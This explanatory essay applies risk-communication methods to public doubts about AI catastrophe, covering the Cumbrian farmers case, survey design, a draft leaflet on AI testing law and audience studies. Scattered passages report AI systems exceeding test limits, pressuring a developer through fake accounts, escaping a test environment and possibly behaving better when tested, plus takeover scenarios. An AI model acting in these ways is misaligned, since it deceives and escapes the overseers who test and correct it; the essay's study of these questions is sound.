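| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*: existential risk | No | No | No | A public talk | Before and after, one audience |

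## Deciding whether a lay doubt about AI catastrophe is a mistake

Suppose several people tell an interviewer that governments should deal with climate change before AI. The research team has to classify this difference from the expert model, then use that classification to decide what its leaflet will try to change. If these people lack knowledge, the team should give them information about AI that they haven't heard. If they are in error, the team should explain why. If they simply care more about the climate, the difference is legitimate and the team shouldn't try to change their ranking. If they have noticed something the experts missed, the team should revise the expert model.

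How the team labels a doubt also affects how it evaluates the leaflet. A reader who finishes the leaflet and still puts climate change first counts as a failure if the team called that view an error, but not if the team called it a difference of values.

Misjudging whether a lay doubt is a mistake does harm either way. Fischhoff, in *Risk* (1989), a guide to controversies about hazards, warns that experts may deny the public education it needs if they wrongly assume it understands an issue, or deny it a hearing if they wrongly assume it doesn't. Without better evidence, he would start by assuming that people who disagree have a reason. Teams writing a leaflet may be tempted to assume the opposite, because they need errors to correct. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* points out that researchers may begin by assuming that experts and the public differ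 enough to justify a message, which isn't always true.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

The deficit model attributes public disagreement to a lack of knowledge. The best-known case against it concerns hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, whom Wynne interviewed after the Chernobyl nuclear accident for *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992).

In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the Cumbrian hills. Scientists first said it would have no effect. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in an area that included about 500 Cumbrian farms. Scientists expected the ban to last three weeks, but the government extended it indefinitely, and about 150 farms were still under restriction years later.

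The scientists had based their forecast on alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The hills have acid, peaty soils, where caesium stays available to roots, so the grass kept contaminating the sheep. Officials advised farmers to keep their lambs until caesium levels fell. Some who did lost their right to compensation because they hadn't sold in time.

The farmers had knowledge that the scientists needed. In one experiment, scientists spread a mineral called bentonite on plots of hillside to see whether it would bind the caesium, and fenced in sheep on each plot. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, then quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. Another official expected contamination to fall once the sheep were eating imported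 fodder such as straw, but one farmer had never known a sheep to show any interest in straw.

Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site. A reactor fire there in 1957 had spread caesium over much the same hills, and the authorities had kept much about it secret. Scientists replied that the mix of caesium isotopes, which decay at different speeds, was a "fingerprint" of Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

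So the farmers were partly right, though not always for good reasons. One farmer thought that steam from Sellafield's cooling towers left radiation where it hit the hillsides. Wynne notes that low cloud and mist can leave heavy deposits, but that doesn't show that the steam was radioactive.

When Wynne's team asked farmers why they doubted the isotope fingerprint, many talked about the 1957 fire. The interviewers thought at first that the farmers were avoiding the question, then realised that this was their answer. They didn't believe the evidence because they didn't trust the institutions behind it. A team that followed the deficit model might have written them a clear leaflet about isotopes, which would not have addressed their distrust.

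Later writers sometimes overstate how much the farmers knew. Schmid (2016), for example, says they made more accurate predictions than the scientists did. The farmers were right about fenced sheep and about how quickly a flock would strip the valley grass, but Wynne doesn't report that they predicted how caesium would behave in peat. The scientists were wrong about that, as persistently high readings over the next two years showed.

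The farmers were also unusual lay people, because they had spent their working lives on those hills and were in effect specialists without formal qualifications. The case shows that a panel of scientists can leave out people who know the subject, but not that a random member of the public would have known better. Wynne (2008) complains that several widely cited critics have misread his argument, and asks whether such disputes are about knowledge or about people's concerns and what the issue means to them. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* accepts that the scientists ignored good advice but questions Wynne's larger theory that both groups were defending their social identities. A mental-models team can learn from the ruined experiment without settling that debate.

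### Whether interviews would have caught the mistakes

Supporters of the mental-models method can reply that its interviews are meant to correct the expert model as well as the lay one. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff report in Issues in Science and Technology that these interviews almost always reveal surprises. An interviewer who asked a Cumbrian farmer how sheep behave on a fenced plot would have learned enough to redesign the bentonite trial.

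Interviews with farmers would probably not have exposed the error about soil. But some ecologists told Wynne they had known the caesium would persist and had told the government so, though its official advisers mostly thought like physicists. The team would have needed a broader panel of experts as well as lay interviews.

Interviews would have revealed the farmers' distrust, but it is harder to fit into a diagram of caesium moving from soil to grass to sheep, which has no box for a past cover-up. If the decision is whether to follow official advice, the officials' record is relevant and should have a box. The interviews would also have to be private. Farmers wouldn't repeat their suspicions to reporters, partly because friends and relatives worked at Sellafield, and Wynne thinks an attitude survey could easily have recorded these farmers as "don't knows".

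The research team must decide which remarks improve the diagram and which are misconceptions. Researchers who are sure that fears of an AI takeover are silly could interview people well and still mark every such fear as an error. The team should therefore agree on a rule for sorting remarks before reading the transcripts.

### A test with four classes

One workable rule sorts each claim by what it would take to settle it.

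| Class | How to recognise it | What the message can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | Existing evidence settles it, and rival experts accept the answer | Correct it if it is wrong | "AI only does what programmers wrote" |
| Disputed cause or forecast | Well-qualified experts give different answers | Explain the dispute and how many experts take each side | "We'll always be able to switch it off" |
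| Value or priority | People could agree on every fact and still differ | Leave the ranking alone, but supply facts it depends on | "Helping people who are hungry now matters more" |
| Judgment about trust | It concerns the honesty or competence of a person or organisation | Give the record and let readers judge | "AI companies exaggerate the danger to get attention" |

A lay belief is a misconception only if it is mistaken about a checkable fact, but it can be one even if some people still argue for it. *The Limits of Science Communication*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of a mental model that denies climate change despite overwhelming evidence. A few dissenting scientists don't make that denial a disputed forecast, so a team needs to set the minimum level of expert disagreement for calling a forecast disputed.

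Specialists can mistake a person's values for ignorance. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff point out that medical scientists recommend a vaccine because its benefits outweigh its risks across the population, while each patient decides for themselves in their own circumstances. A patient who hesitates may know everything the scientist knows. People can also mistake a specialist's preference for a finding. Fischhoff distinguishes expert opinions, which concern facts in a person's own field, from "the opinions of experts" about what society should do. An AI researcher who says that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority is partly giving an opinion of the second kind.

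Communicators can't correct distrust by asking for trust. *Between inflated expectations and inherent distrust* (Fritz, Losi and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that people judge climate scientists by competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. People who distrust them often mention unclear sources of funding. A leaflet about AI could therefore state who paid for a safety test, who could have stopped the results from being published and whether the same group's earlier forecasts came true. The Cumbrian farmers looked for similar things, and they particularly despised scientists who made confident mistakes and didn't admit them.

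Coders should classify claims rather than people, because one sentence can contain several claims. They should also date each label, because expert views can change. In 1986 the scientists treated Chernobyl as the sole source of the caesium, so a coder who relied on them would have marked the farmers' suspicion of Sellafield as a misconception. A few years later, the same coder would have had to mark it as at least half right.

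### The reasons Americans gave in 2023

In 2023, Rethink Priorities collected a good set of doubts for trying out the test. It asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and why, then coded the answers of the 342 who disagreed. The respondents came from an online panel and had a median age of 30, so the percentages don't represent the country. One answer could count under several headings.

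| Reason | Share of the 342 | Main class |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | Value or priority |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Disputed forecast |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | A fact about today joined to a forecast |
| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% | A fact about programming joined to a forecast |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% | Facts about present abilities joined to a forecast |

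**Other priorities.** Someone who ranks nuclear war or climate change above AI catastrophe is not necessarily mistaken. The ranking depends partly on facts, such as how likely each disaster is, but also on what people think anyone can do about each one. Fischhoff defends people who neglect a large hazard because they see no effective action, and spend their effort where they think it will make a difference. But some of the answers contain forecasts. One person thought environmental change would make us extinct "way way sooner" than AI could. A team could give that person the evidence on both dangers without arguing about the ranking.

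Some of these objections may also have come from the statement's wording, which puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. "Alongside" could mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same list, and a person could reject the first claim and accept the second. An interviewer would have asked the people who objected which meaning they had in mind.

Many experts share the forecast that AI will not cause extinction, so a coder shouldn't call it an error. One person thought that governments using AI against their own people were a much greater danger than a rogue system. If such a government became permanent, that would be an AI catastrophe without extinction.

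In late 2026, it is still reasonable to think that AI systems can't yet cause extinction. METR bases its low estimate of the risk from Anthropic's models mainly on the models' limited abilities. But one respondent's description of AI as "just taking information and rewriting it" is now wrong, because AI agents write programs, change files and act across websites.

Many people concluded that because AI is not dangerous now, there is no need to worry about it now. This conclusion needs further assumptions, for instance that we will notice the danger in time and can prepare quickly once we do. Experts disagree about both, so a leaflet shouldn't tell readers that these assumptions are false. It could point out that the conclusion depends on them, using the example of a smoke alarm, which is worth fitting before there is a fire.

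The claim that AI will do only what people program it to do is the clearest misconception in the set. Developers train modern systems on examples and feedback rather than writing a rule for each action. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes went beyond the test that the UK AI Security Institute had set it. Another respondent thought companies could control exactly what AI does because they had filtered out illegal and sexual content. The filters show that companies have some control, but the institute's test shows that it isn't exact.

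Correcting a layperson's misunderstanding of AI doesn't settle whether people will keep control of it. One respondent, who admitted to not fully understanding AI, asked why nobody could just shut off the computer. People usually can shut off today's systems. Specialists disagree about whether that will remain true of much more capable systems, which might copy themselves or hide what they are doing. A sizeable minority of machine-learning specialists share the respondent's view that people will still be able to shut them off.

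**Capability.** Several people argued that AI can't be dangerous because it has no consciousness or emotions. Even if they are right about consciousness, the inference is mistaken, because Carlsmith's argument doesn't require AI to be conscious. Two people thought AI would need a physical body. Claude Mythos 5 put pressure on a real developer using only fake accounts, so a system can affect people without a body. Whether that would ever be enough to cause extinction is another forecast.

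The plain factual errors are therefore mostly under the two smallest headings. At most 47 people, about 4% of everyone Rethink Priorities asked, gave either reason. More may hold these beliefs, because the question didn't ask about them directly and nobody coded the answers of those who agreed with the statement. But a leaflet that corrected only misconceptions would not address what most of these doubters said.

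It might not change the others' minds either. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know their real reasons for doubting, or may have several, so someone who learns that AI isn't programmed line by line could fall back on another objection. If the goal is to inform, that person has still learned something true.

### Two expert groups, two lists of errors

Marking whole conclusions right or wrong gives opposite results depending on the standard. In an invented sample of 100 people, 40 think AI takeover is a serious danger, 35 think it can't happen and 25 have no view. A team using Carlsmith's chain would count the 35 as mistaken, while a team using Narayanan and Kapoor's account would count the 40. If a leaflet then persuaded ten of the 40 that takeover can't happen, the first team would record ten more errors and the second team ten fewer.

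People who think fear of AI catastrophe is a mistake can build on Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption and human safeguards. Intelligence alone doesn't open a bank vault or command an army, and no AI failure so far has come close to a catastrophe. Fear also does harm if it leads voters to support a ban that does little about fraud, surveillance or bad medical advice.

People who think it is a mistake to dismiss AI catastrophe have an equally serious case. Their argument requires only a machine that oversteps its limits to finish a task, not one that hates people, and competition gives companies reasons to grant such systems access to money, laboratories and other computers. Containing weaker systems also proves little about whether people could contain one more capable than its operators. Even an unlikely catastrophe can deserve attention if the loss would be permanent.

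These cases conflict less than their labels suggest. Carlsmith put the chance at more than 10% but didn't claim it was more than half, so someone who says takeover probably won't happen may still agree with him. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophe is unlikely, which is different from thinking it impossible. Coders should therefore record how strongly a person holds a belief and distinguish "it won't happen" from "it can't happen".

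The reasons people give are easier to judge than their conclusions. One person may fear AI because he believes a chatbot has secretly become conscious and told its makers so. Another may dismiss the danger because she thinks programmers wrote every line of the chatbot's replies. The leaflet can tell him that no established test shows that a chatbot is conscious, whatever it writes about itself, and it can correct her belief about the replies. Both might keep their conclusions for better reasons. To check for their own bias, the coders could reverse each claim and ask whether they would still give it the same label. For example, if they label "AI will certainly kill us" an error because nobody can be certain, they should also label "AI will certainly stay under control" an error.

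This approach doesn't have to treat a deadly danger as a matter of opinion, though a person who thinks the risk is 10% might object that it does. People can act on a disputed risk, as the threshold for the incident-reporting rule showed, and a leaflet can explain that without calling those who disagree ignorant.

### What lay people might know about AI

Fischhoff distinguishes disputes in which lay people know only what experts tell them from those in which they have information of their own. In the first kind, he thinks it would be hard to justify using the public's view of the facts, and that education is the better answer. His examples of the second kind include an inquiry into a pipeline in northern Canada, where local people knew about risks from moving ice that the planners did not know about. Machine operators, too, have often noticed faults that the designers missed.

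The comparison seems fair for some parts of an AI diagram. A nurse may know whether staff on a busy ward really check a computer's advice. An office worker may know that managers waive safety procedures near a deadline, and a civil servant may know how long an agency takes to act on a warning. This knowledge bears directly on arrows such as "testers catch it" and "people act on the report", which a machine-learning researcher may know little about. What these people say is a good reason to add a box or consult a specialist in organisations. But each has seen only one or two workplaces, so it is much weaker evidence about governments in a crisis.

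Experience with past predictions can also support a doubt. One Rethink Priorities respondent remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and observed that 39 years later we were still here. Fischhoff thinks that people who have seen confident scientific beliefs overturned have reason to widen the range of error around an expert's estimate. Doing so makes precise promises of safety less credible, as well as precise predictions of doom. Failed predictions of smaller disasters are a fairer test than failed extinction warnings, because nobody would survive to remember an extinction warning that came true.

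The case is weakest for how AI systems behave. Millions of people use chatbots and know from experience that they make things up or flatter their users. However, the farmers had watched the same sheep and hills that the scientists were studying, while most chatbot users have never seen an agent with access to a company's network, let alone a future system. One person inferred from Siri's trouble with dictating text messages that dangerous AI was far off. Siri's failures are real, but they reveal little about the most capable models. People who spend their days trying to make those models misbehave have experience closer to the farmers', whether or not they have a degree.

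Nobody seems to have tested how far this lay knowledge goes, though it wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could ask office workers and AI specialists to forecast how many firms in an industry will still require a human to approve payments made by AI a year later. They could also ask heavy chatbot users and specialists to predict what a model will do in 20 unfamiliar situations, then run the model and score the predictions. If the office workers beat the specialists, some of the workers should join the panel for that arrow. If the chatbot users did no better than guessing, the team would have less reason to change its diagram when an interviewee says that AI would never disobey.

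## Surveying beliefs, then writing and testing the message

Once a team has sorted the beliefs from its interviews, it needs a confirmatory survey to find out how common each one is. If 100 of 1,000 randomly chosen people say that federal law already makes companies submit their AI to outside tests, the true share is probably between 8% and 12%, a much narrower range than 20 interviews can give. The team can also reuse the survey's questions later to test the message.

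### Turning beliefs into questions

Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom prefer true-or-false statements to multiple-choice questions, because a list of options is more likely to give away the right answer. They suggest also asking people how sure they are, from 50% (just guessing) to 100% (certain). This identifies people who are certain of a wrong answer and need correcting, as well as people who are only 55% sure of a right one and may need help too. A "don't know" box is quicker, but it lets people hide weakly held beliefs. Options such as "maybe true" and "maybe false" are a compromise.

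For a decision about a law requiring outside tests of advanced AI, the survey might include these statements:

| Statement | Answer format | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| "Programmers write a rule for everything an AI system does" | True or false, and how sure | False |
| "Federal law makes companies let outsiders test advanced AI before release" | True or false, and how sure | False, unless a bill passes first |
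| "Experts agree that people will always be able to switch AI off" | True or false, and how sure | False |
| "People will always be able to switch AI off" | Probability from 0% to 100% | None, because experts disagree |
| "Governments should deal with climate change before AI" | Agree or disagree | None, because it is a priority |

The table covers switching AI off twice because the team can score what people know about the experts' dispute, but not their own forecasts.

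A questionnaire can also settle questions that the interviews raised. *Confirmatory Questionnaires* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of climate-change interviews in which many people seemed to confuse "climate" with "weather". "Switch off" may be similarly unclear when the subject is AI, since one person may imagine closing an app and another shutting down every copy of a system in several countries.

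Simpler wording doesn't always make a survey question clearer. Surveys about inflation often ask about "prices in general" to avoid the technical term. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom report that some people think of their own shopping when they read this, especially items such as petrol whose prices have changed a lot, and that answers vary more than when the question mentions inflation. A team that replaced "advanced AI system" with "smart computer" might get answers about phones. Researchers should therefore ask a few people to think aloud as they fill in a draft. They should also give all respondents the correct answers at the end, because people who repeatedly see a false statement may later remember it as true.

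The answer format also matters. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls on the chance that advanced AI will cause extinction or leave humanity largely powerless. People gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons showing ranges, which included "less than 1%" and "1–5%" and may have made low answers seem more acceptable.

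### Ranking the gaps

A common mistake may have little to do with the decision. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), on Punya Mishra's blog, reports a poll in which 45% of people thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script, 6% thought a person writes each reply, and only 28% knew that it predicts words from learned patterns. The database belief could be dangerous for someone asking about medicines, but it has little bearing on a testing law.

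To rank the gaps, the team can multiply the share of people who hold each belief by the share of those people who would change their choice if they learned the truth. In this example, the 45% and 6% come from that poll and the other inputs are invented:

| Belief | Share who hold it | Share of them who would change their choice | Share of all readers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law already requires outside tests | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
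| Programmers write a rule for everything AI does | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| A person writes the chatbot's replies | 6% | 20% | 1.2% |
| A chatbot looks up answers in a database | 45% | 2% | 0.9% |

The most common mistake comes last.

The middle column is the hardest to fill in. Researchers usually check whether people who hold a belief make different choices from people who don't. In an HIV/AIDS study that Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom describe, a few interviewees had wrong ideas about how to use condoms. The survey showed that these ideas were common even among otherwise knowledgeable people, and that those who held them tended to have riskier sex.

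Such a link doesn't prove that correcting the belief would change the choice. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, people who scored well on knowledge of AI wanted stricter regulation. This may be because knowledge made them cautious or because cautious people had read more. A better way to fill in the column is to tell a random half of the respondents the correct fact and then ask everyone about the law. The institute's survey also suggests that a team shouldn't rely on people's claims of expertise, because those who claimed the most experience with AI tended to have views similar to those of low scorers.

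The survey can also reveal correct beliefs that are widely shared, and Morgan and colleagues recommend building the message on these. For example, if most people already know that AI companies are racing one another, the message doesn't need to include that.

### A message of about 120 words

Suppose the reader is an American deciding whether to support a law that requires outside tests. A first draft might read:

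> Bills before Congress would make companies let outsiders test their most advanced AI systems before release, which no federal law now requires. Nobody writes a rule for everything such a system does, so companies find faults by testing it. In one British government test, a system overstepped its limits in 9 of 43 runs. Experts disagree about whether future systems could escape human control. Some fear these systems will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Others, 37% in one small survey, expect them to be tools with no goals of their own. Tests may miss dangers if a system recognises a test and behaves better. Testing also costs money and can delay useful products. Is an earlier warning worth the expense and delay to you?

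Each sentence has a purpose:

| Sentence | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "Bills before Congress..." | Tells readers which decision the facts are for |
| "No federal law..." | Corrects the mistake at the top of the ranking |
| "Nobody writes a rule..." | Corrects a misconception and explains why anyone needs to test AI |
| "In one British government test..." | Shows that tests can find real faults, and how often this one appeared |
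| "Experts disagree..." | Presents the contested link as contested |
| "Some fear..." | Gives the worried experts' main reason |
| "Others, 37%..." | Gives the doubters' main reason and shows that they are not a tiny fringe |
| "Tests may miss dangers..." | Gives a reason why the law might not work |
| "They also cost money..." | States the price of the law |
| "Is an earlier warning..." | Leaves the decision to the reader's values |

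The draft gives no probability of catastrophe, because a reader who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely could still want a cheap test. But it also leaves out how much the tests would cost, which could matter more. The cost depends on the bill, so a final version should name one bill and estimate the cost of its tests.

Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom put average adult literacy in the United States between the seventh- and ninth-grade levels. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the school grade a reader needs:

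0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The draft has 121 words, ten sentences and about 190 syllables, so its score is 0.39 × 12.1 + 11.8 × 1.57 − 15.59, or about 7.7. People may still not understand a text with a good score, because the formula doesn't measure meaning. For example, "goal" is a short word, but readers may not know what it would mean for a machine to have one.

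### Reading aloud

Members of the intended audience then read the draft aloud and comment on it, as they did with the carbon-storage fact sheets. A reader of this draft might take the 37% to mean that the other 63% of experts expect AI to seek power, though some may have been undecided. The team could prevent this misreading by also giving the share who disagreed.

Concrete examples carry a similar risk. Zhou and colleagues showed people sample chatbot conversations to illustrate risks. One participant saw a chatbot refer to a user's age and concluded that it was secretly collecting data. Another took an example about privacy as evidence that a chatbot could retrieve a real person's medical records.

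Readers can fill gaps in a text with ideas from films. When Engagious told its focus groups about the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though the script had mentioned Hollywood, which may have prompted them. If a reader of the draft responds to the sentence about the British test with "like Terminator", the interviewer should ask what the reader thinks the system wanted.

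### The randomised test

The revised message then needs a randomised test, ideally with three groups. The first reads the message, the second reads the same facts as a plain list (the content-matched control), and the third reads an existing news article about the bills. The message's design helped if the first group does better than the second, and the choice of facts probably helped if the second does better than the third. Only one of the 12 evaluations in the review by Boase and colleagues included a content-matched control.

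Suppose that half of the people who read the list can answer a question correctly, and the team wants to be able to detect a rise to 60% among those who read the message. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect that isn't there and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These choices give the figures 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of people in each group:

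n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.50)²

This comes to 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per group. To detect a rise of only five points, to 55%, the team would need about 1,560 per group. The team should also allow for inattentive participants. Zhou and colleagues excluded 40 of their 540 recruits, or 7.4%, for failing an attention check. At that rate, the team would need to recruit 416 people per group, or 1,248 in all, to keep 385 in each.

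### Measures that work when experts disagree

The team can use true-or-false questions to test whether readers learned the settled facts, but for the disputed parts it needs measures that don't assume one side is right.

The team could test whether readers understand each side's reasons by asking them to write down why some experts fear losing control of AI and why others don't. Experts from each side would then mark the account of their own view from 0 to 4, without knowing which text the person had read. The reader's result should be the lower of the two marks. Someone who gets 4 for one side and 0 for the other has the same average as someone who gets 2 for both, but only the second person has shown some understanding of both sides.

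Readers' confidence should also match the evidence. If people are 85% sure of their answers on average but only 60% of the answers are right, they are overconfident by 25 points, and a good message should narrow that difference. This calculation doesn't work for forecasts that nobody can check yet, such as whether people will lose control of AI. For these, the team can count how many readers are completely certain that it will happen and how many are completely certain that it won't. A message that makes only one of these groups less sure may be one-sided.

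Finally, people's choices should fit their own values. Before people read either text, the team could ask whether they would rather avoid a three-month delay to useful AI products or have a better chance of catching a dangerous fault. Suppose half choose each answer, and 60% of each half support the law after reading only the news article. Among those who read the message, support might be 80% in the cautious half and 40% in the half that dislikes delay. Overall support is 60% with either text, so a team that looked only at the total would conclude that the message had no effect.

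If support is 60% in both halves even after people have read the message and their knowledge has risen, the message has probably failed. The facts may have been irrelevant to the choice, or readers may have doubted that the law would work as described. The team would then have to return to its ranking of the gaps, and perhaps to its interviews.

### Less trust, but no clearer choice

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues on health advice from chatbots came close to this kind of failure. People who read the warning cards trusted chatbots less than people who saw only the usual disclaimer, but they were no more confident about when to rely on one.

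Trust fell by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones. Explanations of how chatbots work lowered it by a further 0.21, but this wasn't statistically significant. With 384 card readers split into two roughly equal groups, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.29 or more, so it doesn't show that explanations are useless.

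Many participants wrote that they would check important information, but few said what they would check or how. The cards had described a danger without helping participants decide what to do.

The cards' effect depended on what people already knew about chatbots. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, the people who knew least trusted chatbots most and were surest about when to use them. The cards brought the trust of the least informed closer to that of better-informed participants, but only the better-informed became more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. This analysis was exploratory and measured knowledge with only two questions. Still, a team testing a message about AI law should check whether it helps only people who already follow the subject.

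The effect also varied by task. The cards made people less inclined to prefer chatbots to a web search for medical questions and for help living with a health condition, but not for companionship. A single measure of trust would have hidden this difference, just as a single measure of worry about AI could hide whether readers had changed their minds about a particular law.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

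A message about AI catastrophe could make readers care less about the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about either extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not style.

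Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms, by 0.18 points.

The best evidence for distraction comes from the second experiment, in which extinction headlines lowered ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found a change of 0.11 in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance, so the drop in the second experiment was probably chance too.

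These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make individuals dismiss bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about politics, because people can rate every problem as serious, but a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the findings don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't report whether readers understood how a catastrophe might happen. A full leaflet might affect people differently from a headline, so a team could easily add a question about present harms to its own test.

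### More concern without more understanding

The survey at Harvard in March 2026 shows how little we can learn from a rise in concern. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, put objections to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin's paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event.

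The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who wanted the risk to be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it.

There was no control group, and another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If those who left early were less impressed, the figures exaggerate the effect. People may also have felt they should give a higher answer after a talk arguing for one. Organisers of an oversubscribed event could create a control group by allocating seats by lottery and sending the same survey to those who missed out.

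Kestin and Soares also found that people became more confident in their estimates, especially newcomers, whose confidence rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale. They interpret this as evidence that people had really updated their beliefs. It could equally mean that people had become overconfident, because an hour's discussion doesn't settle a question that divides specialists. Kestin and Soares would have had to ask people to explain both sides' reasons to tell which.

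Wilson's pilot study had a similar weakness. Each of 100 people read one of four texts warning about AI risk, and 79% then said they were more concerned. But the study had no control group, and it relied on participants to judge how much their own concern had changed. Twenty of the participants were friends and relatives of the researcher.

In one of the AI Impacts polls, researchers gave some people what they introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, though it said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third of the 11 arguments for how compelling people found it. Readers can evidently call an argument compelling without noticing that it doesn't support its conclusion, so a team shouldn't treat such ratings as evidence of understanding. Trippenbach and colleagues also collected ratings of this kind.

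Counterarguments may have a large effect on concern. In the first AI Impacts poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate of the danger and seven raised it. In the main poll, which listed none, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The polls were small and informal, and the researchers didn't assign people to the two versions at random. The draft about the testing law puts its doubts near the end, so a team should reverse the order for a random half of readers to see whether people give too much weight to the last point they read.

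### When one side's experts reject the text

A message can test well with readers and still be unfair to some of the experts it describes. When Field asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one said people rule it out as impossible. Another said the most pressing danger was not "evil AI" but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". A leaflet that corrected only one of these misconceptions would be unfair to the expert who named the other.

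The team should therefore show the draft to several experts from each side and ask them to mark any sentence that is false or misrepresents their view. A supporter of Narayanan and Kapoor might object that the draft reports a system's misbehaviour without mentioning the ordinary safeguards that limit the damage. Someone closer to Carlsmith might object that the draft gives a percentage for the doubters but not for the worried. Both complaints are reasonable and easy to address. If nearly all the reviewers from one side still reject a sentence after revision, the team should drop it or let each side write its own version. But the team shouldn't change the text because a reviewer complains that it doesn't persuade readers to support or oppose a ban.

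Experts' reactions can also suggest that a message may be misleading. At Harvard, two of the ten self-described experts in the audience lowered their estimate of the danger and none raised it, while newcomers' estimates rose. Two people are far too few to show that experts found the talk misleading, but a similar split in a larger test would be worth investigating.

Rival experts can agree on a text. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a joint essay that Kapoor and colleagues from both sides published in November 2025, states that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions and that independent audits would be prudent. A message about a testing law could truthfully report that agreement, but it would also have to mention experts who oppose such a law, or readers might think that none do.
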